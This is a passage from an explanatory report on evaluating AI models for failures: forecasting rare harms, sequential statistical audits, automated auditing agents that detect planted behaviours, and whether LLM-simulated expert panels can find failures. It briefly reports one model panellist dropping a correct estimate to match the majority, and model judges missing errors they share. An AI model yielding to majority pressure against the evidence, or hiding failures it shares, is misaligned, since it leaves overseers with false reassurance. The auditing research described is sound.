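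Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

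The method's tests must resemble real use, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast depends on just ten values, so a different sample of prompts can change it. The method can also take a lot of computation. For one experiment, the researchers generated at least a million outputs by running each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times. The developer must also already know which failure to count and have a scorer that can detect it.

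A Delphi panel's ratings can't replace a measurement like this, because a plausibility rating of 6 out of 9 doesn't correspond to any particular failure rate. But a panel could help estimate how often a failure would happen in use. The health assistant in the earlier example failed in 34 of 50 conversations (68%) in which a chemotherapy patient had taken a medicine that reduces fever. The company also needs to know how common such conversations are. If it has no records to count, a panel of nurses could estimate that, which is much closer to the job RAND designed the method for. If they estimated one conversation in 50,000, the assistant would be expected to fail this way in about one conversation in 74,000.

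### Choosing test cases as the results come in

Experts usually choose each test based on what they have already seen. If a chatbot gives a bad answer about one medicine, a pharmacist will try similar medicines next and may stop once the problem seems clear. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it violates the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. Someone who runs a standard significance test after every result and can stop at any point will eventually "find" a problem that doesn't exist.

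Zhou and colleagues solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose a company requires a model to be right at least 90% of the time in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets that the model is right only 60% of the time in one group. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 4, because a wrong answer is four times as likely at 60% accuracy (40%) as at 90% (10%). Each right answer multiplies the money by 60/90, or about 0.67.

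If the model really is right 90% of the time, the bets neither gain nor lose on average:

0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 4 ≈ 1

The chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the next case and whenever the auditor stops. If the first four answers are wrong, wrong, right and wrong, the money goes from $1 to $4, $16, $10.67 and $42.67. Since that is above $20, the auditor can stop and report a failure mode with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

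Zhou and colleagues run a second test to decide when a model has passed. The auditor sets a budget of cases in advance and can't declare a pass before reaching it. Even then, a pass shows that the model is sound only if this auditor's search would have found a failure had one existed. In their simulations, auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed models that had a weakness, because the plan rarely led them to it.

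In the experiment on clinical notes, the software auditor gradually learned to focus on the model's weak categories. An auditor that knew those categories from the start needed even fewer cases. In the simulations, an auditor with perfect knowledge needed only about 15 to 25 cases. These results are the best statistical argument for bringing in experts, since a good guess about where to look can save a lot of testing. But Zhou and colleagues supplied that knowledge themselves and haven't tried the method with human auditors.

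The method shows whether a failure mode exists, not how often it occurs overall. In these experiments, the method also required the failure mode to affect a group that made up at least 5% of the cases. The paracetamol failure affects far fewer than 5% of all health conversations, so the company would have to audit a narrower set, such as conversations with chemotherapy patients who report a temperature.

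### Checking that a failure stays fixed

Software's clearest advantage is that it can repeat the same test on every new version of a model. If a new version passes all 30 of the health-assistant company's permanent paracetamol tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. To lower that upper limit to 1%, the company needs about 300 independent conversations with no failures, which software can write and run each time the model changes.

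Someone still has to check that the new tests measure the right thing. Anthropic built an agent that designs and runs a test for whatever behaviour a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. If the health-assistant company had the same success rate for its 19 confirmed failure modes, about two of its tests would be faulty. The agent's mistakes were concentrated among subtle or rare behaviours, so the faulty tests would probably be for the failures that made a panel worthwhile.

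The scorer has to stay the same too. Wan and colleagues had a model judge rate outputs for harm from 1 to 5. With the same ratings, the failure rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as harmful and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. A company that changes its scorer between model versions should also use the new one on the old outputs, because otherwise it might mistake the effect of a higher cutoff for an improvement in safety.

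A panel would be slower at these checks and probably less consistent, because members change their minds or leave. But experts are useful for occasionally writing new variations, since a fix may not cover them, as Ziegler and colleagues found with their filter.

### Cost, speed and repeatability

These examples aren't a fair contest, because the people and software had different tasks, but they give a rough idea of scale.

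| Exercise | People's time | Material |
|---|---|---|
| The invented health-assistant panel | 72 hours, plus facilitators, over three months or more | 240 transcripts |
| Anthropic's four human teams | 1.5 to more than 70 hours per team | One model, with training data for three of the teams |
| One person with an automated agent | 2 hours | Five models, about 2,100 transcripts |

The two hours don't include building and running the agent. Anthropic described its automated auditing agent as the most labour-intensive part of its assessment of OpenAI's models. Automation moves some of the work from reading outputs to building tests and checking what they flag.

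Once the tests exist, software costs much less per case than an expert. If the health-assistant company ran 300 conversations for each of its 19 failure modes, it would have 5,700 outputs to check for every new version. At five minutes each, one expert would need 475 hours to read them, which would cost $142,500 at the $300 an hour assumed earlier.

Repeatability also makes it easier to learn which methods work. Anthropic could start many copies of its agent from the same point and measure how much each tool helped. A person can play the game only once, because afterward they know the answer. This limit matters less when the company just wants to find failures, but it makes research on human panels slow and expensive.

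### Using both

Zhou and colleagues recommend combining experts' knowledge with searches guided by data. The experts help when there are few results to go on, while a systematic search can eventually reach weaknesses they didn't suspect. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) suggests dividing an audit into tasks that software does alone, tasks in which it assists people and tasks reserved for people. For the health assistant, the division might look like this:

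1. The panel names failure modes in an open round, and the facilitators keep every report.
2. Software writes variations of each case, along with matching conversations that shouldn't trigger the failure. An expert checks a sample.
3. Experts label some of the new outputs, and the company measures how many of the failures its scorer recognises. If it recognises too few, people keep scoring that failure mode.
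4. Software searches for related weaknesses and estimates how often each failure happens.
5. People read the worst individual transcripts and those on which the scorers disagree. Anything new goes to the panel's next round.
6. Software repeats the tests whenever the model changes.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole design. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment supports having a person read the transcripts that software flags, but it didn't use a panel. The evidence for the other steps comes from separate studies, and it isn't clear that the feedback rounds add anything to a good open round.

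### A fair trial

A trial could answer that question if it gave four groups the same conversations and the same budget.

| Group | Method |
|---|---|
| Software | Engineers use any automated tests they like |
| Experts without feedback | Panellists answer alone, then review their answers alone in later rounds |
| Experts with feedback | Panellists follow the same schedule but see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds |
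| Experts and software | A smaller panel names failures, and software tests them |

The comparison between the two expert groups matters most for the Delphi method. Both groups read the same transcripts and have a chance to reconsider their answers, which alone improved people's answers in some earlier experiments. If the group that also gets feedback finds more real failures, the feedback is probably the reason. The facilitators should use the same rule to combine the reports within each group, so that neither group benefits from better merging.

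Half the failures could be planted, so that the researchers know how many of those there are to find. The planted failures should vary in rarity, and existing scorers should be able to detect some but not others. The people who plant them shouldn't belong to any of the groups being compared. The engineers' tools shouldn't be tested on the same failures they were developed on, as Anthropic's agent was. Some of the material should contain no planted failures, so that the trial also measures false alarms.

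The other half should be natural, because planted failures may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Nobody will have a complete list of the natural failures, so the researchers would have to pool the reports from every group and confirm each one without knowing which group reported it. They could then count how many of the confirmed failures each group found. This wouldn't reveal failures that all four groups missed.

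*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares automated methods under equal numbers of queries, and measures both the variety of their findings and how many attacks succeed. Equal numbers of queries wouldn't be fair to an expert panel, which can read only a few hundred transcripts. A trial that includes a panel should instead give each group the same budget, which should cover facilitators, engineers, computing and the cost of false alarms. It should report each group's time separately from its spending, since a company may need an answer before a release. The main result should be the number of distinct failure modes confirmed, not the number of instances.

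Such a trial would need many panels, because panellists who see each other's answers influence one another, so each panel counts as a single result in the statistical analysis. Suppose feedback raises the share of planted failures found by ten percentage points, and results typically vary between panels by about the same amount. The researchers would need 17 panels with feedback and 17 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At twelve experts and $21,600 per panel, the trial would require 408 experts and cost about $734,000, excluding facilitators' pay.

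The researchers could reduce the number of panels needed by having every panel work on two datasets, one with feedback and one without, in random order. If a panel's results on the two datasets are moderately correlated (0.5), ten panels would be enough. That would require 120 experts and cost about $432,000. But panellists who saw feedback on the first dataset might read the second one differently, so the researchers would have to check whether the order affected the results.

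## Can language models replace the panel?

Language models could replace the experts, replace the facilitator, or join a panel of people. Models have done well at estimating quantities from written evidence, and they can draft a facilitator's revisions if people check them. But no one seems to have published a test of whether a simulated panel can find unknown failures in AI data, and such a panel may well miss the same failures as the model it is examining.

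### How a simulated panel works

The most careful tests of models as panellists are in *Scalable Delphi*, which ran Delphi studies with language models in every role:

1. The researchers write a question and assemble the evidence, such as a description of a hacking task.
2. They give one model five personas. For cybersecurity, these were a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer.
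3. Each persona separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
4. A model acting as facilitator summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying which persona made them.
5. Each persona reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
6. The researchers combine the final estimates, usually as a mean or median.

Nobody can check most of the quantities that such panels estimate, so the researchers tested the method indirectly.

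One calibration test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with published success rates for AI agents. The panel estimated one agent's hidden rate from the other agents' rates. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the test used a single round without feedback, so it isn't evidence that Delphi rounds help.

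To test whether the panel's judgments depended on the evidence it was given, the researchers withheld the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero. On the third, where they measured it within each type of task, it fell from 0.71 to 0.30. The judgments evidently did depend on this information, and most of the benefit came from the information identifying the agents.

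The researchers also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals with AI help were to develop malware, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by only 5.0 points. In a study of ransomware, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both came close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for counts. In the most extreme scenario, the humans' median estimate was 30 attackers, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. In a study of melting ice sheets, both models' estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median.

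These are good results for estimation, but the researchers told the panel what to estimate each time. A panel looking for failures has to work out what to ask about.

### An outlier that gave way

The ransomware study includes a real case of one panellist disagreeing with the majority. The panellists had to estimate the average ransom from evidence that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. Eight of the ten simulated panellists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The wording was ambiguous, so their reading was understandable, but the researchers hadn't intended it.

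Each model's panel had one member that started from $550,000. After the feedback, the Opus member cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." The GPT-5.1 member kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were counting victims who paid nothing.

The Opus panellists' written reasons didn't include the figures they had started from, so the facilitator couldn't have explained the disagreement to them. The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. After they reworded the question, every panellist's estimate for the mildest scenario came within 6% of $550,000. A facilitator can't read human experts' thoughts like this, or rerun the study with panellists who have forgotten the first attempt.

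In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) expected simulated panels to be largely free of pressure to conform because their members have no strong personalities. The Opus panellist in the ransomware study is a counterexample. About half of its reasons mentioned the feedback or the panel's average, compared with fewer than 1% of the human experts' reasons. The humans also moved towards the average but rarely said so.

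### More consensus than the human experts

Models can agree with each other more than people do without being more accurate. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about how AI would change pathology by 2030. The experts reached consensus on 141 questions (78.3%). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 reached consensus on 83.3% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model and its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary.

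Each of these "panels" was one model answering the same prompt five times, with no personas and no feedback. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so consensus is almost guaranteed. At that setting, the three models failed to reach consensus only on questions where they hadn't given enough numerical ratings. Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions, but its ratings differed significantly from the human experts' on 46.1% of them.

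The extra consensus therefore results from the set-up and isn't a strength. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that it shows consistency rather than validity. The models could still be right, since their predictions about 2030 can't be checked yet. But they reached consensus on at least 33 of the 39 questions on which the human experts hadn't. If the experts had good reasons to disagree, someone who read only the models' results wouldn't learn those reasons.

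### Do different models make different mistakes?

A panel of different models should be better than one model answering five times, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than similar models from different companies, so using models from different companies may not add much variety.

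Some of this overlap might occur among people too, because some wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this, and also shows that the choice of models can matter a great deal. In its four examples of model pairs answering difficult science questions, both models gave the same wrong answer in 2.1% to 46.5% of the cases where at least one was wrong. Some of that range reflects how often each model was wrong, but a company choosing models for a panel should still measure their overlap.

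A study of legal questions shows why a simulated panel shouldn't decide by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, and the votes don't show which ones to trust. A company looking for AI failures, however, can test a failure that only one model reports.

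*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a more alarming average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. This probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), and sharing the same outcome by itself makes the models' errors similar.

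This effect can be large. Suppose two people independently pick random forecasts around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for events that happen half the time. Both are about 50 points too low when the event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.96. The human figure also comes from a different study, so it may not be comparable.

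### Personas or different base models

The ransomware study compared two ways of adding variety to a simulated panel: giving one language model different personas, and giving different language models the same persona.

| What differs between panellists | Average difference before feedback | Average difference after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The persona | 2.4 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
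| The base model | 4.8 percentage points | 4.4 percentage points |

After one round of feedback, the personas agreed on almost everything. In the malware study, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the panel's estimates by only 2 to 3 points. *Beyond the Hivemind* (2026) cites research that reached a similar conclusion and described personas as "different masks on the same face". More varied personas might do better. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) examines ways to choose or generate them, but to make writing more creative rather than to find more failures.

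Personas could still help direct a model's attention. If a company asks a model to read a transcript as a chemotherapy patient would, the model may be more likely to consider what medicines the patient has taken. However, the persona can't supply medical knowledge that the model lacks.

*PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) uses three base models from different companies and asks each to restate the task in its own words before scoring. This might have exposed the misunderstanding about ransoms. But it also excludes any model that departs from the intended meaning, so a facilitator who had misread the question might exclude the only model that understood it. The paper presents its method as a complement to human experts, not a replacement.

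Simulated panellists can also differ in the examples they learn from. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DeLLMphi, which showed each simulated panellist different examples of work by superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). The system closed about a quarter of the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. This is evidence that simulated panels can improve forecasts, but not that they can find AI failures.

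### Models as facilitators

In their own study, Nello and colleagues tested AI as a facilitator. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines, such as mRNA vaccines. If fewer than 75% of a panel agreed with a statement, the facilitators revised it and the panel voted again.

People wrote the revisions for one panel. For the other, an AI system looked for references in the panellists' comments, summarised the supporting documents, retrieved relevant passages and drafted a new version with reasons for each change. Two researchers checked every draft.

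| Who drafted the revisions | Consensus before revision | Consensus after revision | Gain as a share of statements needing revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| AI, with human checks | 13 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 (73%) |

The AI-assisted panel gained more statements only because it had started with fewer. Its members were more critical before any revisions. The gains were nearly equal as a share of the statements that needed revision, though the study is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. No panel voted again on unrevised statements, so some of the gain may have come from giving people a second look. Nello and colleagues conclude that the AI substantially reduced the workload, but they didn't measure how long the work took.

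The AI's task was to make statements more acceptable, which could be harmful when the goal is to find failures. "Treats a normal temperature as reassuring when a medicine may have lowered it" could become "should consider the patient's medicines". Everyone would agree with the new version, but the company would no longer know what to test. Even small edits matter, because a lone report could easily be a single sentence that begins with "However". The researchers made only four minor changes to the AI's revisions, and three of them deleted a sentence like that, though those sentences may have been unnecessary.

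A safer use of a model would be to check the facilitators' merging by searching for comments that no item on the list covers. Software can also shorten a list without favouring the majority. When Bertolotti and Mari's simulated panel produced too many questions, their program repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest, so the unusual ones remained. This works less well when two different failures have similar descriptions.

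### Mixed panels

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the same questions as small panels of senior experts. They tested this arrangement in three stages.

They first asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, using only public evidence available at the time. Their results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions (95%), but their discussion reports 84% of 32.

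Six sleep specialists and Gemini separately answered 20 questions about insomnia. Gemini sided with most of the specialists on 19. The exception was about dual orexin receptor antagonists, a class of sleeping drugs. The specialists gave mixed ratings and were cautious about the long-term evidence, while Gemini endorsed the drugs without reservation.

In the last stage, Gemini and panels of six senior experts answered the same questions about endurance and strength training. Gemini differed from the experts' consensus on only 4 of the 159 strength-training topics. Speed and Metwally thought its answers on those four lacked the experts' practical judgement.

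The reasons differed more than the ratings did. On insomnia, Gemini's answers cited published evidence and general principles but, unlike the specialists' answers, never drew on experience, practical constraints or the timing of treatment. In the chemotherapy example, the patient advocate made the kind of point that Gemini left out. A model's answer could include the fact, found in medical texts, that paracetamol hides a fever and still leave out how easily a patient forgets the warning about it.

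The study can't show whether Gemini improved the panels, because no comparable panel worked without it. Each panel also answered only once, so nobody revised an answer after seeing Gemini's. A single facilitator prepared the questions, classified the reasons and judged how well Gemini's answers matched the experts'.

Models may also be unable to fill in for panellists who drop out. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that Mueller and colleagues tried to imitate individual experts with models, in case any missed later rounds, but did not succeed.

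### When a simulated panel finds nothing

In AI evaluation, the simulated panellists may be the same model that the company is testing, or one trained on similar data. If the health assistant overlooks the paracetamol because of a gap in that data, the simulated panellists may overlook it too. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related problem in model judges, which marked a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake themselves.

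Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its assistant has a particular failure, and a panel reviews the relevant transcripts without reporting it. If the panel would have noticed the failure 90% of the time and never reports failures that don't exist, the chance that the assistant has it falls to about 9%. But if the panel shares the assistant's blind spot and would have noticed the failure 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%.

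The failures the panel reports are just as useful despite a shared blind spot, because the company can test them regardless of who suggested them. Models and people also don't always miss the same things. In Cecil and Freedman's study of medical answers, GPT-5 flagged hundreds of errors that human readers had accepted.

The company could estimate how much a simulated panel misses by giving it transcripts with failures that people have already confirmed, as long as the model hasn't seen descriptions of them in training. The health-assistant example has 19 confirmed failures, including six that only one person reported. A simulated panel that finds most of those six is probably worth consulting. If it finds only the failures that several people reported, the company shouldn't be reassured when the simulated panel finds nothing in other transcripts. This check can't reveal blind spots that the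 models share with the human panel.

### Widening the list

Simulated panels can be useful even if they are incomplete, because they are cheap enough to run often. Repeating the ransomware study cost $10.94 with GPT-5.1 and $75.59 with Opus 4.1, and took about 11 minutes with each. The hypothetical human panel cost $21,600 and took months. A company could run simulated panels on several base models every time it changed its assistant, and give the panels' suggestions to human experts.

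Checking the suggestions would cost much more than generating them. To confirm the paracetamol failure, the company wrote 100 conversations and had two clinicians read the replies. If each reply takes a minute to read and clinicians charge $300 an hour, the reading costs $1,000. Checking 40 extra suggestions this way would cost $40,000, nearly twice as much as the human panel.

Once the open round is over, human experts could rate the models' suggestions alongside their own to help the company decide which to test first. If five personas running on one model all report the same failure, the facilitators should count that as one report. They should also record which model made each suggestion. If testing rarely confirms one model's suggestions, the company can test them last.
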